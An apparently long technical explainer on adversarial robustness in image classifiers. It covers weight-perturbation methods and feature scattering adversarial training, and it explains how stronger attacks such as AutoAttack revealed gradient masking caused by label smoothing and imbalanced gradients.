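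GRACE freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a low-rank addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. The adversarial shift takes the same form, so the perturbed weights are

W₀ + BA + B′A′

GRACE estimates each layer's curvature from squared gradients and gives the weight shift B′A′ a higher rank in sharper layers, which lets it act in more directions. A separate loss term keeps an image's features similar when the input or the weights change.

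The GRACE paper fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and attacked it using PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. GRACE reached 22.4% robust accuracy, while WiSE-FT, which blends the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, had 0%. On pictures unlike the training data, GRACE had 57.0% accuracy, close to the original CLIP's 57.4%, while the adversarial fine-tuning method TeCoA had about 38%.

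These results are for the whole system, so they do not measure the effect of the weight shift alone. TeCoA was almost as flat as GRACE, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 1.8 against 1.6, compared with 3.3 for WiSE-FT. Rescaling the weights can distort this measure, but it suggests that flatness is not the main difference between GRACE and TeCoA. Their distances from the original weights differed far more, at 47% of the original weights' length for TeCoA and 9% for GRACE. Across the methods, a greater distance went with a larger loss of CLIP's original abilities (a correlation of −0.82), so the low-rank training probably explains much of GRACE's advantage on unfamiliar pictures.

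### Robustness to altered weights

All the methods above perturb the weights only during training and are tested on altered images. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* instead tests the trained network on unaltered images, with random noise like that in hardware added to its weights.

A ResNet-18 trained normally classified 79.3% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Adding weight noise of strength 0.07, measured relative to the largest weights in each filter, cut this to 47.1%. Training with random weight noise of strength 0.08 gave 77.1% without corruption and 61.4% under the same 0.07 noise. Training noise somewhat stronger than the expected corruption generally worked best, in line with a PAC-Bayes bound derived in the same study. SAM did poorly against strong corruption because large worst-case shifts left gradients too small for effective training. Gradually increasing the size of the shifts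 reduced this problem.

Random noise clearly helped against hardware noise, unlike in adversarial training, so the two kinds of robustness call for different training. An attacker chooses a separate change for each picture, while hardware noise randomly alters the weights that are used for every picture.

Weight perturbation has also been tried in language-model unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon. A little further fine-tuning can restore that knowledge, so researchers have used SAM-style training to try to keep it suppressed even at the worst nearby weights. This addresses the threat more directly than it does for image classifiers, because fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. However, the training covers only a limited radius, and longer fine-tuning can move the weights beyond it.

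### Comparisons with AWP under AutoAttack

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* reports results for both RWP and AWP in the same set-up on wide networks, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Training method | AutoAttack, no weight shift | AutoAttack, AWP | AutoAttack, RWP | RWP's gain over AWP, AutoAttack | RWP's gain over AWP, PGD-20 |
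|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.18 | 53.63 | 54.61 | 0.98 | 4.30 |
| TRADES | 52.64 | 55.32 | 57.20 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| RST | 59.71 | 59.80 | 60.36 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

For plain adversarial training, less than a quarter of RWP's PGD-20 gain over AWP remains under AutoAttack. RWP's accuracy is 62.87% under PGD with either 20 or 100 steps, but it falls to 56.62% under an attack that uses the difference between class scores instead of the cross-entropy. The researchers took their results as evidence against gradient masking, but this drop suggests that cross-entropy attacks considerably overstate RWP's robustness here.

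Gowal and colleagues' results imply a variation of about 0.35 points. Measured against that, the gains over AWP for adversarial training and TRADES are larger than chance would readily explain, but the gain for RST is less certain. All three gains would look secure if judged only by the reported spreads under AutoAttack, which are at most 0.11 points.

RWP's lead over AWP is also less certain because Wu and colleagues' own AWP results are all higher than those in the table. Compared with their results, RWP's lead shrinks to 0.57 points for adversarial training, 1.03 for TRADES and 0.31 for RST, and only the TRADES gain is still clearly larger than the expected variation. RWP also benefited from using the loss threshold that did best on CIFAR-10 test images, although a wide range of thresholds beat AWP under PGD-20. RWP's clean accuracy was 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than AWP's in all three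 cases.

Adding S²O to TRADES gives lower robust accuracy than adding AWP. On a WideResNet-34-10, Jin and colleagues list 54.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for TRADES with S²O and 55.32% for TRADES with AWP. Pang and colleagues reached about the same accuracy as TRADES with S²O by tuning TRADES alone, so better training settings could account for S²O's apparent gain over the original TRADES result.

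## How does feature scattering work?

Feature scattering, introduced in *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019), perturbs the input pictures rather than the weights, within the same budget as ordinary adversarial training. It alters a whole batch of pictures together, without using their labels, so that their features end up far from those of the clean batch. The features are used only to choose the direction in which to move the colour values, and despite the method's name, they are not perturbed directly. An ordinary attack instead uses the correct label to raise the loss on each picture separately.

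### Label leaking

Zhang and Wang leave out the labels partly to avoid label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found label leaking in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. After training with the one-step fast gradient sign method, the network classified perturbed pictures much more accurately than clean ones. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies a perturbed picture correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when the attack did not.

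A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is w · x with w = (3, 1), and a positive score means class A while a negative score means class B. With a budget of 0.1, the one-step attack changes every picture of class A by (−0.1, −0.1) and every picture of class B by (0.1, 0.1). The change depends only on the label, so a flexible network could learn to recognize the change and ignore the rest of the picture. In a deep network the gradient differs from picture to picture, but Kurakin and colleagues believe a single step is still predictable enough for the network to recognize.

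In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took many small steps. Label leaking is therefore a weak objection to standard adversarial training, which uses seven or ten steps. It matters more for one-step methods such as feature scattering.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend another remedy, which is to give the attack the network's own predicted label. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that one-step training avoids the problem if the attack starts from a random point or targets the wrong class that the network most easily confuses with the right one. In the published NeurIPS reviews of Zhang and Wang's *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019), one reviewer asked how feature scattering would compare with PGD training that does not use true labels. That comparison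 would show how much the rest of the method adds.

Labels may not be the whole cause either. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found higher accuracy on attacked pictures than on clean ones even when the attack had no access to the true labels. It attributes this to one-step training, which can change the loss so that a small step along the gradient lowers it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) also shows that one-step training can reach a degenerate solution, in which a linear approximation no longer predicts the loss and multi-step attacks still succeed. Removing the labels does not prevent this kind of gradient masking, and feature scattering also uses a single gradient step.

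### The data manifold

Zhang and Wang also argue that label-guided attacks distort the data manifold, the thin region that realistic pictures occupy among all possible combinations of colour values. These attacks push pictures towards the current decision boundary, which tilts the manifold where the boundary is close and shrinks it where the boundary is further away. Adversarial examples also tend to lie in large shared regions, so the altered pictures crowd together there. According to Zhang and Wang, training on such pictures teaches the network about its current boundary at the expense of how the original data are arranged.

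They illustrate this with a drawing of two-dimensional data, which explains the idea but is not evidence that it happens with real pictures. It also makes sense for label-guided attacks to move inputs toward the decision boundary, because the network's mistakes lie on the other side. A method that spreads its pictures more widely may train less on the inputs an attacker would choose. The manifold argument therefore explains high clean accuracy more convincingly than high robust accuracy.

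### Optimal transport between two batches

To measure how far a batch has moved, the method first needs a cost for each pair of pictures. Let f(x) be the features of x. The cost between clean picture i and altered picture j is the cosine distance

C_ij = 1 − f(xᵢ) · f(x′ⱼ) / (‖f(xᵢ)‖ · ‖f(x′ⱼ)‖)

The cost is 0 if the two feature vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The published code (*attack_methods.py*) uses the network's class scores (logits) as the features, not the output of an earlier layer.

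One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why Zhang and Wang chose the cosine distance. It is an odd fit for class scores because it can be zero when the model's confidence changes and positive when the output probabilities stay the same. If two scores go from (2, 0) to (4, 0), the probability of the leading class rises from 88% to 98%, but the distance is 0 because the direction is the same. If they go from (2, 0) to (3, 1), the probabilities do not change, but the distance is about 0.05.

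Optimal transport then combines the pairwise costs into one distance between the batches. It treats each batch as a set of equal piles of material and finds the cheapest way to turn one set into the other. For n pictures, each with a mass of 1/n, the distance is

D = min over T of Σ T_ij · C_ij

Here T_ij is the mass moved from clean image i to altered image j. The entries of T must be nonnegative, and each row and column must sum to 1/n.

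In a batch of two pictures, each picture has a mass of ½. If C₁₁ = 0.9, C₂₂ = 0.2 and C₁₂ = C₂₁ = 0.3, matching each picture to itself has a transport cost of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55, and swapping the partners has a transport cost of ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.30. If each picture keeps mass t for itself and sends the rest to the other, the transport cost is 0.30 + 0.5t. This is lowest at t = 0, which is the full swap, so D = 0.30.

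Picture 1 has moved far from its own clean features, but this adds little to the distance D because pictures 1 and 2 have nearly swapped places. If they swapped exactly, D would be zero. If only picture 1 moved onto picture 2's features, the move would count in full, because no altered picture would be near picture 1's old position. Maximizing D therefore favours changes that move the batch as a whole to new positions over changes that merely rearrange it.

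### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Finding the best T exactly is a linear programming problem. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, describes the computation as prohibitive beyond a few hundred points and proposes adding a term that favours spread-out plans. The solution is then a table of the values e^(−ηC_ij) with each row and each column multiplied by a suitable constant. A larger η means less spreading. To find the constants, one rescales the rows and the columns in turn until both have the required sums, as *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes.

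For the two-picture example with η = 10, the plan assigns a weight of about 0.46 to each swapped pair and 0.04 to each picture's match with itself. Its transport cost is 0.32, slightly more than the exact minimum of 0.30. With η = 50, the difference is negligible.

Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, mention one exact method, which treats the problem as a minimum-cost flow through a network. They also prove that Sinkhorn's method can approximate the distance in time nearly proportional to n², the number of pairs. An exact solver can handle a training batch of around a hundred pictures, but training repeats the calculation for every batch, so the approximation is mainly for speed.

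### One training step

For each batch, the published code does the following:

1. It computes the class scores of the clean pictures with the current network.
2. It adds random noise within the budget to every colour value.
3. It computes the class scores of the noisy pictures, the cost of every pair, and an approximate matching T.
4. It takes the gradient of D with respect to the noisy pictures, moves every colour value one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and brings any value outside the budget back to its edge.
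5. It updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the altered pictures, with smoothed labels.

The random start is more important here than in PGD. If every picture is unaltered and the plan matches each one to itself, the distance is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so the attack would have no direction to move in. Cross-entropy usually has a nonzero gradient at an unaltered picture, so a label-guided attack can start from there.

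The step is as large as the budget of 8, but the altered pictures do not all lie at the edge of the budget. For example, a colour value that starts 5 levels below its original ends 3 levels above it if the gradient is positive.

T depends on the altered pictures, but we can treat it as fixed when computing the gradient. Because T is the optimal plan, a very small change in it does not affect D to first order. In the two-picture example, the optimal plan matches altered picture 1 with clean picture 2, so the step pushes altered picture 1's features away from those of clean picture 2 rather than from its own clean features.

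Label smoothing of 0.5 gives about half of the target probability to the correct class and five or six per cent to each of the other nine. These labels guide the weight update, but the attack doesn't use them directly. They affect it only because the transport costs are defined by the scores of a network trained on labels.

The method needs two backward passes per batch, one for the pictures and one for the weights, while training with seven-step PGD needs eight. The matching and an extra forward pass for the clean pictures add some time. Taking one step instead of seven saves more time than the matching adds, though one NeurIPS reviewer worried that the matching would make feature scattering take more computation than PGD training with the same number of steps.

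### Two different objectives

Standard adversarial training is a min-max problem, because the attack and the weight update work on the same loss in opposite directions. In feature scattering, they work on different quantities:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), where x′ maximizes D within the budget

This is bilevel optimization, in which the solution of one problem becomes an input to another. A low training loss therefore means something different here than in the min-max problem, where a better attack brings the training loss closer to the worst loss within the budget. A better search in feature scattering finds a larger D, which may not raise the loss.

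Suppose a picture has scores of 2.0 for the correct class and 1.5 for the only other class, which gives a loss of 0.47. One change within the budget gives scores of (1.5, 2.0). The network now misclassifies the picture and the loss rises to 0.97, but the cosine distance from the original scores is only 0.04. Another change gives (2.0, 0), which lowers the loss to 0.13 but has a distance of 0.20. Feature scattering selects the second change because its distance is larger, even though it makes the picture easier to classify. In practice, many changes that produce a large cosine distance also raise the loss, and the method depends on this being common enough.

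The altered pictures stay within the budget, so their loss can never exceed the worst-case loss. Feature scattering therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is what matters for robustness, but nothing in the method keeps the bound close to that loss. PGD training also minimizes a lower bound, but its attack searches directly for the highest loss.

Changing the weights changes which pictures the attack produces. Danskin's theorem allows min-max training to ignore this effect if the inner maximum is exact, but it does not apply to feature scattering, because the attack maximizes a different quantity from the loss that training minimizes. For the single step that Zhang and Wang use, the effect is still zero almost everywhere, because a very small change in the weights does not change the sign of a gradient. The weight update is therefore correct for the pictures it receives,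 but the theorem does not guarantee that it lowers the worst-case loss.

### A regularizer coupled across the batch?

Zhang and Wang interpret their method as ordinary training plus a regularizer (an extra term that discourages some kinds of solution) that links the pictures in a batch. One can always write the training loss this way:

(1/n) Σ L(x′ᵢ) = (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [ L(x′ᵢ) − L(xᵢ) ]

But this equation holds for any perturbation, including random noise and PGD, so it doesn't distinguish feature scattering from other methods. The extra term also isn't a penalty in the usual sense because, unlike the KL term in TRADES, it can be negative. It is negative in the example where the loss fell from 0.47 to 0.13.

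How much the pictures in a batch affect each other depends on T. If the optimal plan matches every picture to itself, each picture moves away from only its own clean features, and the rest of the batch has no influence on it. With two pictures, this happens whenever C₁₁ + C₂₂ is less than C₁₂ + C₂₁. It should be common after the random start, because random noise usually changes the class scores very little. The exceptions are mostly pictures whose clean scores point in nearly the same direction, such as pictures that the model confidently assigns to the same class.

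Sinkhorn's approximation may strengthen the link, because it gives every pair at least a little weight. The cosine distance is almost flat at small angles, so a picture's match with itself contributes only a small gradient. Suppose noise has turned a picture's scores 0.05 radians from their clean direction, and another clean picture's scores are 1 radian away. Per unit of weight, the gradient with respect to the angle is sin 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the picture's own match and sin 1 ≈ 0.84 for the other. The other match can therefore influence the step as much with only about 6% of the weight. Some of the link could come from the approximation rather than from optimal transport itself, though Zhang and Wang did not test this.

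The coupling also affects only the direction of each change, and every picture keeps its own budget ε. *Machine learning adversarial attacks using partial sinkhorn optimization* instead gives the attacker a single transport budget for shifting the whole dataset. The attacker can then avoid using it on examples the model already gets wrong, which is impossible in feature scattering.

### Perturbation types and matching schemes

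Zhang and Wang compared feature scattering with two other ways of making the training perturbations. Random noise within the budget produced by far the least robust networks under PGD, which shows that the gradient step is essential. A label-guided attack did much better than noise, but feature scattering had the highest robust accuracy.

The paper also compares optimal transport with two other ways of matching pictures. Identity matching pairs each altered picture with its own clean version, while uniform matching gives every pair the same weight. Optimal transport gave higher robust accuracy than either. The comparison with identity matching is more informative, because both methods leave out the labels but only optimal transport links the pictures to one another. The result suggests that this coupling contributed to the measured gain. One NeurIPS reviewer wanted the paper to extend this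 comparison to separate the effect of dropping the labels from the effect of the coupling.

Reviewers also questioned the label smoothing of 0.5. One had never seen such a high value in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Another said the paper's supplement showed that a value of 0.8 raised accuracy under the strongest attack from about 60% to 65%, which is a large effect for a setting unrelated to optimal transport.

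### The results reported in 2019

Zhang and Wang reported 90.0% clean accuracy and 70.5% robust accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, compared with 44.9% robust accuracy for standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell to 68.6% under 100-step PGD, and to 60.6% under a 100-step attack that replaced the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss, which is based on the difference between class scores. These robust accuracies were exceptional in 2019, but stronger attacks later reduced them a great deal.

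The gain looks larger than it was because the baseline was low. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain adversarial training with early stopping, and measured against that, the lead under PGD-20 would be about 13 points instead of 26, although the two groups did not use identical set-ups.

The original numbers also gave reasons for doubt. The two 100-step attacks differ only in their loss, and one reviewer noted that they give similar accuracies on a typical adversarially trained network. Here the accuracies differed by eight points, so the cross-entropy attack was missing many adversarial examples that the margin-loss attack found. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 62.9% under PGD with 20 steps to 52.0% with 100, so even the lower figure may be too high.

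The submitted paper had a more serious inconsistency. It reported 59.7% accuracy under a black-box attack, which creates its altered pictures using a different, undefended network, but 60.6% under the strongest attack with full access to the defended network. Lower accuracy under a black-box attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, which two reviewers suspected here. Zhang and Wang replied that they had mistakenly entered results from a full-access attack in the black-box table. The reviewers accepted the explanation and two raised their scores, although one was worried that the error had gone unnoticed before submission.

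Zhang and Wang say on their project page that the corrected black-box results, together with the full-access ones, show a real improvement and not gradient masking. Two of the reviewers still wanted better tests. One considered the gradient-free attack they had added too weak and recommended others. Another objected to how Zhang and Wang had combined five random restarts of the attack. They appeared to have reported the lowest of the five average accuracies, but a picture should count as robust only if it survives all five restarts. If each restart succeeded on a different 10% of the pictures, the lowest average would be 90%, but only 50% of the pictures would survive all five.

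## Why did feature scattering's reported robustness fall under stronger attacks?

Zhang and Wang reported 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released network, its robust accuracy was only 36.64%. The original attacks followed loss gradients that often led away from adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. Heavy label smoothing during training is probably a major cause, although nobody seems to have published a test of feature scattering trained without it.

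### Results attack by attack

The table gives robust accuracy in percent with a budget of 8/255. The logit-ratio attack is AutoAttack's other version of PGD, which does not use cross-entropy. AutoAttack includes only the targeted form of this attack, which tries nine wrong classes in turn. The untargeted form raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently highest. Its figures come from a separate comparison by Croce and Hein.

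| Training method | Reported | Cross-entropy attack | Square Attack | Logit-ratio, untargeted | Logit-ratio, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 59.12 | 48.96 | 37.29 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 66.88 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 66.77 | 36.58 | 29.73 | 26.93 |

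In the original paper, feature scattering led standard adversarial training by 15 points under a 100-step attack with the margin loss (60.6% against 45.4%). Under AutoAttack it is 7.4 points behind. This comparison is not exact, because the two networks in the table have different architectures. But Zhang and Wang also trained a standard baseline on feature scattering's architecture, a WideResNet-28-10, and it had 44.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD. The standard network in the table is only 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under the cross-entropy attack. A similar drop would leave the WideResNet-28-10 baseline at about 44%, still about seven points ahead of feature scattering.

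The original paper reported 68.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack uses better step sizes, which lowered the accuracy by about four points. Switching to the targeted logit-ratio loss lowered it by another 27 points. The original paper also reported 60.6%, which is lower than AutoAttack's cross-entropy result because it came from an attack using the margin loss.

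On the standard network, the three gradient attacks in the table give results within two points of each other, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is about eight points weaker than the cross-entropy attack. On the feature scattering network, Square Attack is five points stronger than the cross-entropy attack, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. The gradients are still useful, since the logit-ratio attacks also follow them and find far more adversarial examples than Square Attack does. The cross-entropy attack is weak here mainly because of how cross-entropy combines the gradients of the different class scores.

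The targeted attack, which tries the wrong classes one at a time, lowers feature scattering's accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the standard network. It runs nine times on each picture and the untargeted attack runs five times, but this is true for both networks, so the extra runs alone do not explain the difference.

The reported robustness of adversarial interpolation and bilateral training fell in the same way. Adversarial interpolation moves each training picture towards another in feature space and alters its label to match. Bilateral training perturbs both the pictures and their labels. A second bilateral network's accuracy under attack fell from 58.6% to 29.35%. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left this network with 64.22% accuracy, compared with 59.09% under the cross-entropy attack, so a gradient-free attack does not always reveal the problem. Both methods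 are related to feature scattering, since all three train with softened labels. Zhang and Wang also developed bilateral training and gave feature scattering a similar training schedule.

### Two terms that pull in different directions

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, trace the failure to the two parts of the margin loss. For a picture with true class y, this loss is z_max − z_y, where z_y is the score of the true class and z_max is the highest score of any other class. It is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so an attack succeeds when the loss becomes positive. Its gradient is a sum:

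∇(z_max − z_y) = ∇z_max + ∇(−z_y)

An attack can follow the first term, which raises a wrong class's score, or the second, which lowers the true class's score. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term dominates and steers the attack in a poor direction.

They illustrate this with a single input x and two class scores, z₁ and z₂. The classifier correctly chooses class 1 at x = 0, and the attacker may move x anywhere between −2 and 2. In this example, which uses invented values, z₁ starts at 3 and z₂ at 1. A small step to the right lowers z₁ at a rate of 1 and z₂ at a rate of 0.5, so the margin loss z₂ − z₁ rises and a gradient attack moves right. It stops at x = 2, where z₁ is 1.5, z₂ is 0.5 and the classifier is still correct. At x = −2, z₁ is 3.5 and z₂ is 4, so the classifier is wrong. An attack that followed the gradient of z₂ alone would have moved left.

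In this example, the successful move raises the true class's score but raises the wrong class's score more. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested a picture on the adversarial interpolation network. Moving the picture in the direction that lowered the true class's score barely changed the margin loss, while moving it in the opposite direction raised the loss sharply.

They also ran PGD-20 on several networks with each term of the margin loss alone. On the standard network, either term alone was a weaker attack than the full loss, as expected with half the loss missing. On the networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training, raising z_max alone was more effective than the full loss. Lowering z_y alone did about as well as the cross-entropy, which suggests that this term largely controls the cross-entropy attack.

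### The imbalance ratio and the margin decomposition attack

To measure imbalance, Ma and colleagues look only at colour values where the two terms have gradients of opposite sign. They divide these into the set A, where the gradient of z_max is larger, and the set B, where the gradient of −z_y is larger. The gradient imbalance ratio is

GIR = max(r_A/r_B, r_B/r_A)

where r_A is the sum of the absolute values of the margin-loss gradient over A, and r_B is the same sum over B. For example, if the gradients for three colour values are (−1, 2, −1) for z_max and (4, −1, 3) for −z_y, the margin-loss gradient is (3, 1, 2). The second value belongs to A and the others to B, so r_A = 1, r_B = 5 and the ratio is 5. A perfectly balanced picture has a ratio of 1.

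Averaged over 1,000 test images, feature scattering had one of the highest ratios, far above those of standard adversarial training and ordinary training. Adversarial interpolation and bilateral training also had high ratios. But the ratio does not measure robustness. MART had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training, which stops perturbing a training image once its loss passes a threshold, yet MART was about 11 points more robust. The ratio is computed from the gradients before the attack begins, and a few attack steps can change them greatly.

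The margin decomposition (MD) attack uses this by following one term of the margin loss alone for its first 20 steps, with a different term in alternate restarts, and then the full loss for the next 80. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and gradually shrinks. On feature scattering's network, ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts left accuracy at 69.35%. The MD attack reduced it to 42.16%, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it to 36.72%. An ensemble of MD and other attacks reached 36.25%, slightly below the 36.65% that Ma and colleagues measured with AutoAttack.

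Fixed-step attacks gave unstable results on this network. With the margin loss and 100 steps, Ma and colleagues measured 69.56% accuracy, nine points higher than Zhang and Wang had reported for the same kind of attack. A difference in step size could explain the gap.

### What label smoothing does to the scores

Label smoothing could produce this imbalance because it trains the network to give all the wrong classes the same score. With feature scattering's smoothing of 0.5, a network that matches its target gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and each of the nine wrong classes 1/18 ≈ 0.056, which puts the correct class's score ln 9 ≈ 2.2 above the others. The scores then give little information about which wrong class is easiest to reach.

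The formula for the cross-entropy gradient, which Croce and Hein give, shows why this is a problem for an attack:

∇CE = (1 − p_y) · ∇(−z_y) + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

Here p_y is the probability of the true class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. At the smoothed target, lowering the true class's score has a weight of 0.5, while raising any one wrong class's score has a weight of only 0.056. The attack therefore lowers the true class's score and splits the remaining weight across nine wrong classes. If a single wrong class had a probability of 0.45 instead, raising its score would have nearly as much weight as lowering the true class's. This differs from the masking in the linear example, where the gradient vanished because p_y rounded to 1. Dividing all the scores by a constant does not fix the problem here, because the nine wrong classes stay tied and the ratio of the weights remains nine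 to one.

The logit-ratio loss behaves quite differently when the wrong classes are nearly tied. In its untargeted form, it is

−(z_y − z₂)/(z_y − z₃)

where z₂ and z₃ are the two highest wrong scores and the picture is still classified correctly. Suppose z_y = 2.2, z₂ = 0.1 and z₃ = 0, so that the loss is −0.955. Lowering z_y by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.002. Raising z₂ by 0.1 raises it by 0.045, about 20 times as much. Under the margin loss, the two changes would count equally. So the ratio gives little weight to the term that misleads the other attacks, which may be part of the reason why it works so well on these networks.

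Results from Ma and colleagues fit this explanation but don't separate it from the effect of step size. When they attacked adversarial interpolation with an ordinary margin loss, trying each wrong class in turn, its measured robust accuracy was still 66.30%. The targeted logit-ratio attack lowered this to 37.53%. However, that attack also starts with large steps, while the margin-loss attack used small fixed ones, and they found that large first steps made their own attack stronger. For feature scattering, trying each wrong class with the margin loss was enough to lower robust accuracy to 43.37%.

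### Is label smoothing the cause?

Ma and colleagues tested label smoothing by training a WideResNet-34-10 with and without it. They set the smoothing to 0.5, the same value feature scattering used. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Training method | One-step attack | PGD | MD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| with label smoothing | 48.09 | 10.86 | 0.00 |
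| Standard adversarial training | 56.88 | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| with label smoothing | 59.10 | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Smoothing added 5.8 points to standard adversarial training under PGD but nothing under the MD attack, and it also raised the imbalance ratio. But the resulting gap between PGD and MD was only 6.6 points, compared with 27 for feature scattering, so some other part of feature scattering's training must widen the gap.

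The single-step attack used in training is a likely explanation. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method, Mask-AT, to test how much false robustness training could produce. Mask-AT adds large random noise to each picture, takes one label-guided gradient step, clips the result to the perturbation budget and trains on it with smoothed labels. With noise of up to six times the budget and no smoothing, a ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under PGD-20. Raising the smoothing to 0.75 increased this to about 75%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The effect was much smaller with ten gradient steps instead of one.

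Mask-AT only loosely resembles feature scattering. Its noise can reach six times the budget, so if its gradient step is as large as the budget, the noise alone determines the final position of about two thirds of the colour values. Feature scattering keeps its noise within the budget, so its gradient affects every value. The experiment shows that single-step training and heavy smoothing can together produce very high PGD accuracy without real robustness, but it doesn't show how much of feature scattering's result they explain.

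Naseer and colleagues attribute the masking to weaker gradients during training. In their proof sketch, they claim that smoothing always brings the target closer to the network's prediction, but this can fail when the network gives the true class a higher probability than the smoothed target does. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, its prediction differs from an ordinary label of 1 by 0.1, but from a smoothed target of 0.5 by 0.4. The tie between the wrong classes seems a better explanation, and it does not depend on that claim.

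The original ablations of feature scattering contain more evidence about smoothing. Zhang and Wang changed only how they perturbed the training images and kept the other settings, including the smoothing of 0.5. A network trained on random noise alone had 29.9% accuracy under PGD-20 and 18.3% under 100-step PGD. Those figures are surprisingly high for training without any attack, and given the results above, much of this robustness is probably false. A network trained with a label-guided attack had 54.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD, almost ten points more than the standard baseline. The training settings might therefore account for about ten points of feature scattering's 24-point lead over that baseline under the same attack.

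None of these experiments trains feature scattering without smoothing and then tests it with AutoAttack. That test would show whether smoothing mainly hides adversarial examples from PGD or also changes the network's true robustness. It is also unclear how much the optimal transport matching helped, because the ablated networks were not tested with strong attacks. It beat identity matching by 12.6 points under 100-step PGD, but on feature scattering's own network that attack failed on about 60% of the images where AutoAttack succeeded.

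Imbalanced gradients can also have causes other than smoothing. The robustness of sensible adversarial training fell from a reported 57.23% to 34.22% under AutoAttack, and Ma and colleagues attribute its imbalance to the loss threshold it uses in training. They also found imbalance in the margin-based training of Ding and colleagues, which may likewise push the scores of the wrong classes towards equal values.

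### Why the original tests missed it

Zhang and Wang had tested their method using attacks with up to 100 steps, two different losses, and adversarial images made on other networks. Each of these checks can reveal some kinds of masking, but they were poorly suited to detecting this one.

More steps help when an attack is moving in a useful direction but has not gone far enough. On feature scattering's network, increasing PGD from ten steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. Ma and colleagues used 400 steps and 100 random restarts on 1,000 images and still measured 64.1% accuracy. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, made the attack weaker. Restarts alone were not enough against feature scattering, but *label smoothing* can be easier to defeat when it is the only defence. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that larger steps,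 restarts and different starting points overcome the apparent robustness it gives.

The black-box attacks had little chance of success either. Zhang and Wang first made altered pictures on an undefended network. Under 100-step PGD, the network trained with feature scattering kept 88.7% accuracy on these pictures, almost its clean accuracy. But such pictures exploit the undefended network's weaknesses, and a network can resist them while having many weaknesses of its own. Zhang and Wang also made pictures on a second network trained with feature scattering, and accuracy on those was 81.0%. That second network presumably had the same imbalance, so the attack would have followed misleading gradients there too.

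A gradient-free attack can fail for the same reason if it estimates the gradient of the same loss. Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with 100 iterations and 8,192 samples per iteration, and it fooled the network on 28.2% of the pictures. When they gave SPSA the two-stage losses of the MD attack, it fooled the network on 45.6%. Square Attack, which does not estimate a gradient, found more adversarial examples than ordinary SPSA.

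Feature scattering also passed the usual checks for masking. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PGD was stronger than a one-step attack (31.4% success against 22.6%), and an attack with no effective limit on its changes succeeded on every picture. For each of 1,000 pictures that had survived PGD, they tried 100,000 random points within the budget and found no adversarial examples. Popovic and colleagues warn that passing these checks is not proof that a defense is free of masking. The clearest clue in the original results was still the eight-point gap between the cross-entropy and margin losses.

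### LAFEAT and the hidden layers

A later attack, *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021), avoids the problem by also using the network's hidden layers. It freezes the network and trains a small classifier on the output of each residual block, a group of layers. Each classifier averages the block's features over the picture and converts them into class scores. The attack then combines the scores from one hidden block with the network's own scores, follows the gradient of the combined loss to alter the picture, and tests the result on the original network. The attack perturbs only the input, within the usual budget.

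Yu and colleagues first attacked only a hidden block, without using the network's output in the loss. The complete network often misclassified the altered pictures too, and for several defences, including feature scattering, attacking a suitable block worked better than ordinary PGD on the output. This fits the explanation based on smoothed labels, because the classifiers added to the hidden blocks learn from ordinary labels. They aren't trained to give the wrong classes equal scores, so their gradients may point more clearly towards a particular wrong class.

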